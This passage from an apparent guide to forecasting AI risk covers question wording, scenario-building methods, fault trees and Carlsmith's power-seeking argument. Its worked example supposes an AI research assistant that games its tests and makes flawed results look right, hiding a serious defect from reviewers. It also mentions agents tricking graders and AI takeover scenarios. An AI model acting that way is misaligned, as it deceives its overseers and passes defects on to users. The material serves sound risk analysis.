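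A forecaster can also ask about a specific event that would be a good sign of the larger one. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" still needs a definition, but it is much easier to define than "war".

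To check that a substitute keeps the original point, the analyst can imagine cases where the substitute would be true and the original claim false, or the reverse. Suppose the question about the assistant were simply how many of its results were wrong. The answer wouldn't distinguish an assistant that was bad at research from one that had learned to make bad work look good. The better wording counts only results that pass the company's tests and fail the unseen checks, because an incompetent assistant's results would usually fail both.

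Some honest mistakes would still pass the first set of tests and fail the second. That is acceptable for this story, because the reviewers approve a flawed result and the defect reaches users whether or not the mistake is honest. It would be a problem in a story about the kind of scheming AI Carlsmith describes, because a low count would prove little. The right substitute for "misaligned" therefore depends on which part of its meaning matters to the outcome.

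### How narrow to make the condition

A condition can be so specific that it almost never holds. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) compares two events that might precede a nuclear catastrophe. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the risk dramatically, but the paper puts its probability at less than 0.001%. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea might have a probability of 1% to 10%, but they would barely change the long-run risk. The most useful questions lie somewhere between the two.

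In the worked example, the condition "staff re-run every result while outside observers watch" is probably too narrow. If 40 companies release models after using such assistants and only one meets this condition, we would learn almost nothing about whether audits work. As Metaculus (2023) explains, only the half of a conditional pair that matches what happened receives a score, so nearly all the forecasts for the audited case would go unchecked. "The company takes some steps to check the work" is too broad, because all 40 would meet it. If the condition were instead that staff re-run a random 10% of results, and 15 of the 40 companies met it, forecasts for both cases could be scored.

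A legislator who wants to require full re-runs needs a forecast conditional on full re-runs, even though they rarely happen. An analyst can supply one, but should pair it with a forecast for the more common 10% audit, which can be checked against actual outcomes.

The timing of the condition also matters. Karger and his co-authors observe that paired questions often mix up what a policy would do with how likely a society is to adopt it by some date. Their example is a carbon tax that would work but appears useless because governments adopt it only after Florida is under water. Similarly, a company might begin auditing after users have lost their files, so the question in the table requires the audit to take place before the release. Karger and his co-authors prefer to have forecasters assume that the policy takes effect immediately. This isolates the policy's effect, but nobody can score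 the answers because the assumed situation will never happen.

### Questions drafted by language models

Writing questions this carefully is slow, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. Bosse and his co-authors, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, gave AI agents news articles and company forecasts to start from. The agents proposed rough questions and added precise criteria. Other agents then rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could look up the answer. The researchers kept only drafts with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of 14,073 drafts.

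An experienced forecaster then resolved 100 of the remaining questions by hand and found three that had no valid answer. From this, the researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions would need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so the questions are probably about as clear as the ones people write, and possibly clearer.

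The questions had to be interesting as well as clear. Outside forecasters rated 149 of them and accepted about 75%. They judged 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Many of the questions were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no.

Most draft questions are poor without such filtering. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model generated about 745,000 questions from news articles, and a second model rejected 60% of them as invalid, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. More than 40% of the questions selected after that gave away the answer in their own text. *FutureSim* (2026) started from over 10,000 articles and kept 330 questions. One rejected question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United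 States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. It was rejected because a model searching the web concluded that people could have worked out the answer in November 2025.

Adler (2025) leads the question team at the forecasting firm Good Judgment. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, he describes faults in the questions that four leading chatbots drafted about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty figures being available. Claude set a threshold of 50% for sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended. Adler expected the models to improve.

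By early 2026 the best models rarely wrote questions that couldn't be resolved, but they were less good at choosing what to ask. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of a larger event. It measured the change by comparing a prediction market's average price in the 24 hours before and after each answer became known. About 95% of the questions from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, were resolvable. On average, the market moved about twice as much around their answers as around a randomly chosen moment, and about an eighth as much as in the largest change identifiable in hindsight. More capable models scored higher, so stronger models released since then may well do better.

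Details of wording made a large difference. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model asked whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another model's question required both an arrest and formal charges. The arrests moved the market's estimate of the chance that the jewels would be returned, but the charges four days later hardly moved it because traders had already reacted. Among pairs of very similar questions that both contained a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds, and 24% ended with different answers.

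An analyst who uses a model to rewrite a story also has to check that the resulting question still tests the story's claim. Bosse and his co-authors wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, so they told the model to put a question's quality ahead of faithfulness to the original idea, and to move numerical thresholds to wherever the answer was most uncertain. In the worked example, a model following those instructions might lower the $1 million threshold to $10,000 because that made the answer harder to guess. The new question would test forecasters better, but it would no longer be about serious defects. Bosse and his co-authors also leave conditional questions to future work, so their results don't show how well a model would choose the condition.

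## Building a set of scenarios from a list of parameters

A story rewritten as clear questions still follows only one path. In the worked example, a rival is about to launch, nobody audits the assistant's results, and the model has a serious defect. Each of these could have gone the other way, so there are eight possible futures (2 × 2 × 2). To cover the other seven, an analyst can list the *parameters* (the features of the world that might vary) and build scenarios from combinations of their values.

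### Listing every combination

Planners call this method *morphological analysis*. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes the steps. The analyst chooses the most important parameters, lists the values each can take, forms every combination of one value per parameter, and removes the combinations whose values can't occur together. Scenario writers usually then group the remaining combinations into a few readable scenarios.

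Seven parameters with six values each give 279,936 combinations, far too many to read through. Analysts therefore check pairs of values and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair. With nine parameters of four values each, this means checking 576 pairs instead of 262,144 full combinations.

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives three reasons for ruling out a pair of parameter values. The first is that the two values contradict each other logically. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, building shelters only in the largest cities was incompatible with giving everyone the same quality of shelter. The second is that the pair conflicts with what we know about the world, as a strategy of preventing earthquakes does. The third is that the pair is possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out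 giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it, because they considered it bad policy.

Ritchey advises analysts to write down why they exclude a combination as soon as they exclude it, because they will soon forget the reason. Forecasters need that record to distinguish impossible combinations, which have a probability of zero, from undesirable ones, which may be quite likely.

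### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis in a 2025 study of advanced AI. Its team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. They cut these to nine, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. For example, they dropped job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are. They also dropped chip supply, which matters mainly because a shortage would make it harder to automate AI research.

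Each of the nine parameters is a yes-or-no question. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. Alignment counts as scalable if someone knows a method that reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to judge their work. The US–China rivalry counts as escalating if both governments have launched big projects to win a race for AI, for instance by investing more than $10 billion. The other six concern useful AI agents, safeguards against misuse, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner among developers, powerful models that anyone can download, and an international safety agreement.

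Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude. Two of the exclusions they describe apply to futures without automated AI research. They removed such futures if they also lacked scalable alignment, because alignment is a less pressing problem when AI is less capable. They also removed such futures if they included an escalating rivalry, because they thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains from automated research.

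| Automated AI research | Scalable alignment | Escalating rivalry | Combinations | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | 256 | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 64 | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | 64 | No |
| No | No | No | 64 | No |
| No | No | Yes | 64 | No |

Each exclusion removes 128 combinations, but 64 of them fall under both, so together they remove 192 and leave 320.

The first excluded combination is possible. It was true when the team did this work, since AI could not speed up research threefold and nobody had a scalable method of alignment. CFG's Plateau scenario, in which AI progress stalls, also seems to fit it, because its AI agents keep learning to trick the software that grades them. The team had in effect decided that alignment was not worth varying in the slower futures. A scenario writer can do this by deleting one set of futures or merging it with another, but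 a forecaster has to merge them, because deleting a set also throws away its probability.

The exclusions also change how common some parameter values are. AI research is automated in half of the original combinations but in 256 of the remaining 320, or 80%. Anyone who treated the remaining combinations as equally likely would conclude that automated research was very probable, even though the increase came entirely from the team's exclusions.

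The team also excluded futures in which open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are powerful but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and they wanted a manageable number of scenarios. However, their list of exclusions pairs powerful open-weight models with *inadequate* safeguards, which is closer to the case they wanted to keep. The mistake is probably in the list, since one of the published endings is about criminals using an open-weight model to attack businesses.

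The fourth exclusion has a similar problem. It removes futures with a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead but no international agreement. The list of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least a year. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone else, the American lead is at least a year, so it counts as narrow only under the second definition. Which combinations remain after all four exclusions depends on which versions are correct, although the total is 210 in every case.

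That is 41% of the original number. Ritchey reports that most models keep 1% to 10%, but that models of the distant future often keep many more, because it is hard to be confident that something will not happen.

The team grouped what was left into ten narratives through discussion. If changing a parameter did not alter a narrative's policy implications, they did not make the variation a separate scenario. They then revised the drafts with help from 20 outside experts. For example, the team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was plausible, so the published version includes both endings.

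CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

### The British government's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used a similar method with fewer parameters. Staff grouped 27 uncertainties under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Two extremes for each heading gave 32 combinations. Staff removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

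The office deliberately left out mostly favourable futures. It wanted to use the scenarios to test new policies, so it assumed that the British government would introduce none, and most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. But the office also called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so the scenarios are conditional on an assumption it expected to be false. Officials can use them as a baseline for judging a policy, but can't infer how likely trouble is from the large share of troubling scenarios.

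GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an updated set of scenarios. It uses six parameters because the office now treats job losses separately from the use of AI. Each parameter is scored from 1 to 5. Whole-number scores allow 15,625 combinations, and the office describes five of them. One of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth, is meant to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

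Two of the others, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, defences against misuse generally keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defences. The comparison suggests that harm depends on more than how capable AI becomes. But people also use AI much more in Open Frontier, so we can't tell from these two scenarios how much of the difference comes from open-weight models.

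GO-Science says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future may mix them or move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore need not add to 100%. A future that begins as Slow Burn and turns into the fifth scenario, Take-Off, could count towards both, which would raise the total. A future in which regulation works well might count towards none of them, which would lower it.

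Neither organisation gives likelihoods. CFG wanted readers to consider each future on its merits, and GO-Science argues that scenarios are for situations in which people don't know the range of possible outcomes, so calculating probabilities would not resolve the uncertainty. GO-Science's argument is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but officials who can't prepare for every scenario still need rough ones.

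### Scoring how parameters affect each other

The pairwise checks in morphological analysis show whether two values can occur together, but not whether one makes the other more likely. *Cross-impact analysis* estimates such effects. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) traces it to a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed for an aluminium company in the 1960s. Each card showed an event and its probability, and a die roll decided whether the event happened. If it did, the players turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed.

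A later version, *cross-impact balances*, uses scores instead of probabilities. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that experts usually score the influence of one value on another from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The table gives invented scores for the worked example. Each row shows how one value affects the values in the columns.

| | Audited | Not audited | Serious defect | No serious defect |
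|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival close behind | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Rival far behind | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Audited | | | −2 | +2 |
| Not audited | | | +2 | −2 |

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each value receives from the other values in it. The combination is *self-consistent* if no parameter has an alternative value with a higher total. In the original story, the rival is close behind, there is no audit, and the model has a serious defect. The close rival adds +2 to "not audited" and −2 to "audited", so "not audited" passes. "Serious defect" also passes, because it receives +1 from the close rival and +2 from the lack of an audit, for a total of +3, while its alternative totals −3. Nothing in the table influences the rival, so either of its values would pass.

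Only one other combination passes the test. In it, the rival is far behind, staff audit the results, and there is no serious defect. Combinations in which the company audits despite a close rival fail because skipping the audit scores higher.

The method is more useful when parameters influence each other in loops. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who may agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, each swayed by some of the others' opinions. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are self-consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both combinations, although neither influences the other, because both listen to Helen. An analyst who considered Tom and Ray separately from the others would miss this.

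Collecting so many scores takes time. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a language model to produce them for a study of Germany's energy transition, with 15 parameters of three values each. The model played five experts, who argued about each score until they agreed. This is quicker than holding a workshop, but agreement among five characters played by one model is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

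Ross and Ross also varied the scores at random and measured how often each scenario remained self-consistent. That percentage shows only how sensitive the scenario is to changes in the experts' scores, though a reader could easily mistake it for the scenario's probability. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) states more generally that this kind of consistency is not a probability distribution over scenarios, and recommends the method for exploring futures and stress-testing plans.

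### Adding the probabilities

A set of scenarios can show which probabilities are worth estimating. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI strategy, builds scenarios from *strategic parameters*, which are features of the world that determine which approaches to governing AI would work. One example combines three possible dates for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, to give nine scenarios. Planners don't need a forecast if a strategy works in all nine, but if it works in only four, they need to know how likely those four are compared with the other five.

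Looking at combinations can also reverse a conclusion. Someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but change their mind if making it safe proved easy. People often lose sight of such effects when there are many parameters. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, who had 486 combinations and so mostly considered one parameter at a time. A study by Kilian and colleagues had more than 15 million. They asked experts to forecast each parameter, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis warns that these scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

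To make forecasts from a set of scenarios, an analyst has to word each parameter as a resolvable question, with answers that cover every possibility and don't overlap. The analyst then has to give every combination of answers a probability, including those that a scenario writer would leave out as dull or unhelpful. The probabilities must add up to 100%. The table shows invented probabilities for the worked example, stated as numbers of futures out of 100.

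| Rival | Audit | Serious defect | Futures out of 100 | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | No | Yes | 16 | Yes |
| Close behind | No | No | 24 | No |
| Close behind | Yes | Yes | 2 | No |
| Close behind | Yes | No | 8 | No |
| Far behind | Yes | No | 36 | Yes |
| Far behind | Yes | Yes | 4 | No |
| Far behind | No | Yes | 2 | No |
| Far behind | No | No | 8 | No |

The two self-consistent combinations cover only 52 of the 100 futures. One of them (a close rival, no audit and a serious defect in the model) occurs in 16 futures. The same combination without the defect occurs in 24, yet the scores ruled it out. The scores correctly show that skipping the audit makes a defect more likely, but they don't account for how rare defects were to begin with.

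The analyst can now make conditional forecasts by counting. Staff audit the results in 50 futures, and 6 of those have a serious defect, so the probability of a defect given an audit is 12%. Without an audit it is 18 out of 50, or 36%. Part of that gap arises because pressure from the rival makes the company audit less and also leads to more defects, whether or not there is an audit.

Forecasters could use CFG's five scenarios in a similar way. They would assign each of the 512 combinations to exactly one scenario or to a sixth group, "none of these", and then estimate the probability of each group. The sixth group might well be the largest.

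There are too many combinations for experts to estimate each one directly. Roponen and Salo instead ask them for the probability of each value and for *cross-impact multipliers*, which show how many times more likely one event becomes if another occurs. In the worked example, a serious defect has a probability of 24% overall and 12% given an audit, so the multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier is the same in the other direction, since the probability of an audit falls from 50% to 25% given a defect. Experts therefore need to estimate only one multiplier for each pair of events.

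Even sensible estimates can contradict each other. In Roponen and Salo's example about planning an imaginary island's electricity supply, an observer's multipliers for nuclear and renewable power lead to probabilities that add up to 101.4%. Their method finds a set of probabilities that adds up to 100% and fits the estimates as closely as possible. It can also show which estimates fit worst, so that the experts can reconsider them.

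Estimates about pairs still don't determine the probability of every combination. For CFG's nine parameters, experts would supply 9 probabilities and 36 multipliers, or 45 figures. Specifying the probabilities of all 512 combinations takes 511 figures, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Many different sets of probabilities would therefore fit the experts' answers equally well, and Roponen and Salo's software chooses one that tends to spread probability evenly. Roponen and Salo reduce the problem by asking which parameters are independent of each other once the values of certain others are known, so that the experts can ignore those connections.

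## Estimating the probability of a chain of steps

A full set of scenarios can require hundreds of probabilities, but a single story needs only one for each essential step. Engineers organise such estimates in two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts from an event and branches into what might happen next. A *fault tree* starts from an outcome and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

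The worked example is about an AI research assistant rewarded for passing tests. Its event tree begins when the company starts using the assistant. At the first fork, the assistant either learns to make bad results look right or doesn't. The analyst gives each branch a probability, assuming everything earlier on its path has happened, and the probabilities at each fork add up to 100%. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for all the paths that end in a serious defect.

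In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Lunt draws a fault tree for a fire protection system that fails to respond to a fire. The system fails if it doesn't detect the fire *or* doesn't release water. Detection fails only if the heat detector *and* the smoke detector both fail. The system doesn't release water if the pump doesn't start *or* the nozzles are blocked. The tree therefore has three *minimal cut sets*, the smallest groups of faults that can cause the outcome: the pump alone, the nozzles alone, and the two detectors together.

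At each "and", the analyst multiplies P(A) by P(B given A), as before. An "or" has a different rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Without the subtraction, the analyst would count every future in which both events happen twice.

Suppose each detector fails in 10% of fires, the pump in 2% and the nozzles in 1% (these figures are invented). If the faults are independent, both detectors fail together in 1% of fires, and the whole system fails in about 4%. But the detectors might share a power supply, so that when one fails the other has a 50% chance of failing too. Both then fail in 5% of fires, and the system fails in about 8%, twice the earlier rate, even though each part is as reliable as before.

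The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a standard guide to the method, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). NASA took longer to accept numerical estimates. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from making more until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

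### Why average probabilities give the wrong answer

If a company doesn't audit its assistant's work, the story has three essential steps: the assistant learns to make bad results look right, its safety report hides a serious fault in the next model, and the fault reaches users within 12 months of the release. Suppose the average probabilities of these steps are 40%, 30% and 25% (like all the figures for this example, they are invented). Multiplying them gives 3%.

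This estimate is too low because the averages combine two different groups of companies. Half have weak oversight, with careless tests and hurried reviewers, and their probabilities are 60%, 50% and 40%. The other half have strong oversight, and their probabilities are 20%, 10% and 10%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such companies over the course of the story.

| | Weak oversight | Strong oversight | All companies |
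|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| The assistant learns to make bad results look right | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Its report hides a serious fault | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| The fault reaches users | 60 | 1 | 61 |

The true probability is 6.1%, about twice the first answer. Weak oversight makes every step more likely, so the share of remaining companies with weak oversight rises from 50% at the start to 75% after the first step and 94% after the second.

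The correct probabilities for the chain are therefore 40%, 40% (160 out of 400) and about 38% (61 out of 160). The earlier figure of 30% for the hidden fault averaged the two kinds of company with equal weight, but three-quarters of the companies that reach that step have weak oversight. To avoid this mistake, the analyst should picture only the companies where the earlier steps have happened and ask what else is probably true of them.

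The 6.1% covers only one route to a serious defect. In the previous section's invented figures, the probability of a defect without an audit is 36%. If both figures are right, other routes must account for almost 30 percentage points. For example, nobody may have tested for the fault, or managers may have known about it and released the model anyway.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to the claim that AI systems will seek power their makers never meant them to have and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

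| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
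| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and calls it highly unstable. He writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline, so it isn't quite the same forecast.

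Open Philanthropy also asked others to review the argument and give their own probabilities, which Carlsmith collects in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be feasible by 2070 (75% against 65%). But he gave only 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe ones, while Soares gave 95% to a similar premise. Little of the disagreement between Thorstad and Soares is therefore about when advanced AI will arrive.

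Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that they gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They put the probability of disempowerment, given the earlier premises, at 5%, compared with his 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith did not change his view much, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because superforecasters' record is less proven on long-term questions.

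### Too many stages

A common objection to such calculations is that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and few people feel comfortable assigning much more than 80% to something uncertain. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% for all six.

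Trump then passed the first four. By Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had pictured the later stages as they looked in August, without allowing for how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to reach them. This is the same mistake as using the 30% average for the hidden fault. The gap between 25% and 74% concerns the later stages in particular, so it is better evidence that the 2% was unreasonable than Trump's success alone, since events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen.

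Yudkowsky says people who make this error often also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, and wrongly avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. He says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others against it.

That advice goes too far. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He accepted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust one's beliefs far enough, but he thought dividing a large question into steps still made people think it through. He noted that businesses estimate what share of people will complete a process in this way, and said it works much better than guessing the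 final rate directly. Carlsmith adds that when an argument has very few premises, it can be easy to overlook how many things have to go right for its conclusion to hold.

A practical check is to estimate the outcome directly, or in fewer steps, and compare the answers. Carlsmith tried this with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He doubts that this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking about the original six. A better test would be to have someone who hasn't seen the longer version estimate the shorter one.

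The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. This gap seems to show the fallacy, but taking medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each consider a different one of three steps certain and give the other two 10%. Each forecaster arrives at 1% overall, but the median for every step is 10%, and the three medians multiply to 0.1%.

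The analyst should therefore compare each person's product with that person's direct estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was one of the first reviewers. His six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65% and raised the multiple stage fallacy as a concern. Combining different people's medians can't explain this gap, because all the numbers are his. His step probabilities could have been too low, or his overall figure could have included catastrophes that the premises leave out.

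A more recent dispute shows that the two sides can usefully argue about the probability of each step. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He multiplied five estimates: a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training will then fail to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods will fail too, a 40% chance that nobody will shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it will be able to defeat humanity.

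Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that this was the multiple stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and said that he was conditioning on the earlier stages, but he may not have adjusted his estimates enough. If ordinary training had failed, the problem would probably be harder than he expected, or developers more careless, and either would make better methods more likely to fail too. Raising the probability that those methods fail from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%.

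Harms also objects to counting a possible worldwide ban as a reason to think the risk is low. Bentham's Bulldog relies on government action in two of his estimates. His 10% chance that nobody builds such agents includes the possibility of a ban, and his 60% chance of a shutdown after a near miss depends on a ban. If we keep his other figures but assume that nobody would shut the AI down, the total rises from 2.6% to about 6.5%. A government deciding how to prepare for a near miss needs both numbers.

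Adding stages lowers the estimate for whichever outcome needs every step to happen, which isn't always the disaster. Harms imagines someone asking whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If 99% seems reasonable for each year, the chance of surviving the century is 37%. Here, survival is the outcome that needs every step. Soares similarly argued in his review of Carlsmith that survival needs many things to go right. An analyst can test for this effect by writing one chain of steps for the disaster and another for avoiding it, since the two results should add up to 100%.

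### Other routes to the same outcome

Kaj Sotala, who studies AI risk, writes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that people mostly discuss a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. His chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* varies each part of that story. There may be one AI or many, it may turn against people at different points, and there are several ways it may gain the freedom to act. An AI with a few crucial abilities may also become dangerous before it is superintelligent. Any one of several routes could lead to disaster, so showing that one route is improbable doesn't show that disaster is improbable.

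Carlsmith accepts that his six premises don't cover every route to catastrophe. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power. He also says he would be a lot less worried if one of his premises turned out to be false, so he evidently doesn't expect the other routes to add much.

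The analyst can't simply add the routes' probabilities, because more than one route may happen. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over people, and notes that an AI that had gradually acquired power might also find a way to make itself much more capable. For two routes with invented probabilities of 20% and 25%, the probability that at least one happens is 45% if they never occur together, 40% if they are independent, and 25% if the less likely route never occurs without the other.

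To find missing routes, the analyst can ask, for each essential step, how the outcome might still happen without it. Some routes will remain unknown, so the tree also needs a branch for "other causes". People tend to give this branch too little probability. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. This group should have attributed 46.8% to "other" to cover the missing branches, but its estimate was only double the first group's. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

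In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. A reader who has seen only one story about an AI disaster may underestimate the total risk for the same reason.

### Too much detail about the routes

Listing more routes can also raise the estimate too far. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people usually give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the ways it could happen, which they called *unpacking*. For example, people think that death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. A detailed list of ways to lose control of an AI would therefore tend to raise estimates of disaster, and a similar list of ways to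 keep control would tend to lower them.

People might take the detail as a hint that the listed causes matter. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. A telephone number gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

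The way an analyst draws the tree has a similar effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people considered a cause more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one, but adding detail to a branch made little difference. Unpacking doesn't always inflate the total. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions under which people's probabilities for the parts add up to less than 100%.

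Small errors add up across many routes. If ten routes that can't occur together each have a true probability of 2%, the total is 20%. An analyst who gives each one 5% will get 50%, though 5% may look reasonable for each route. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point and notes that people rarely do the addition explicitly. They are more likely to say that "the case for X is disjunctive" and leave the listener to assume that the total is high.

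However, a higher estimate after unpacking may be correct. The students with the shortened tree had forgotten real causes, and a longer list would have corrected their estimates. The analyst can separate the two effects by estimating the total before listing the routes. Suppose that in the worked example the analyst first puts all the other routes to a defect at 30%, then lists five that can't occur together and gives them probabilities that add up to 45%. If one of the five is new to the analyst, the total should rise to include it. If the analyst had all five in mind from the start, one of the two estimates is wrong, and they have to find out which. Counting futures out of 100 helps here too, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking had a smaller effect when people judged frequencies.

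### When each step is a range

Analysts are rarely sure of a step's probability and may prefer to give a range. Multiplying even modest ranges produces a very wide one. If each of three steps could have a probability anywhere from 20% to 60%, a threefold range, the product could be anywhere from 0.8% to 21.6%, a 27-fold range. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his six premises, the result varied from about 1% to about 40%.

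The two ends of the range may be very unlikely, depending on whether the analyst's errors are related. In a simplified, invented example, each step's probability is either 20% or 60%, and the analyst considers these equally likely.

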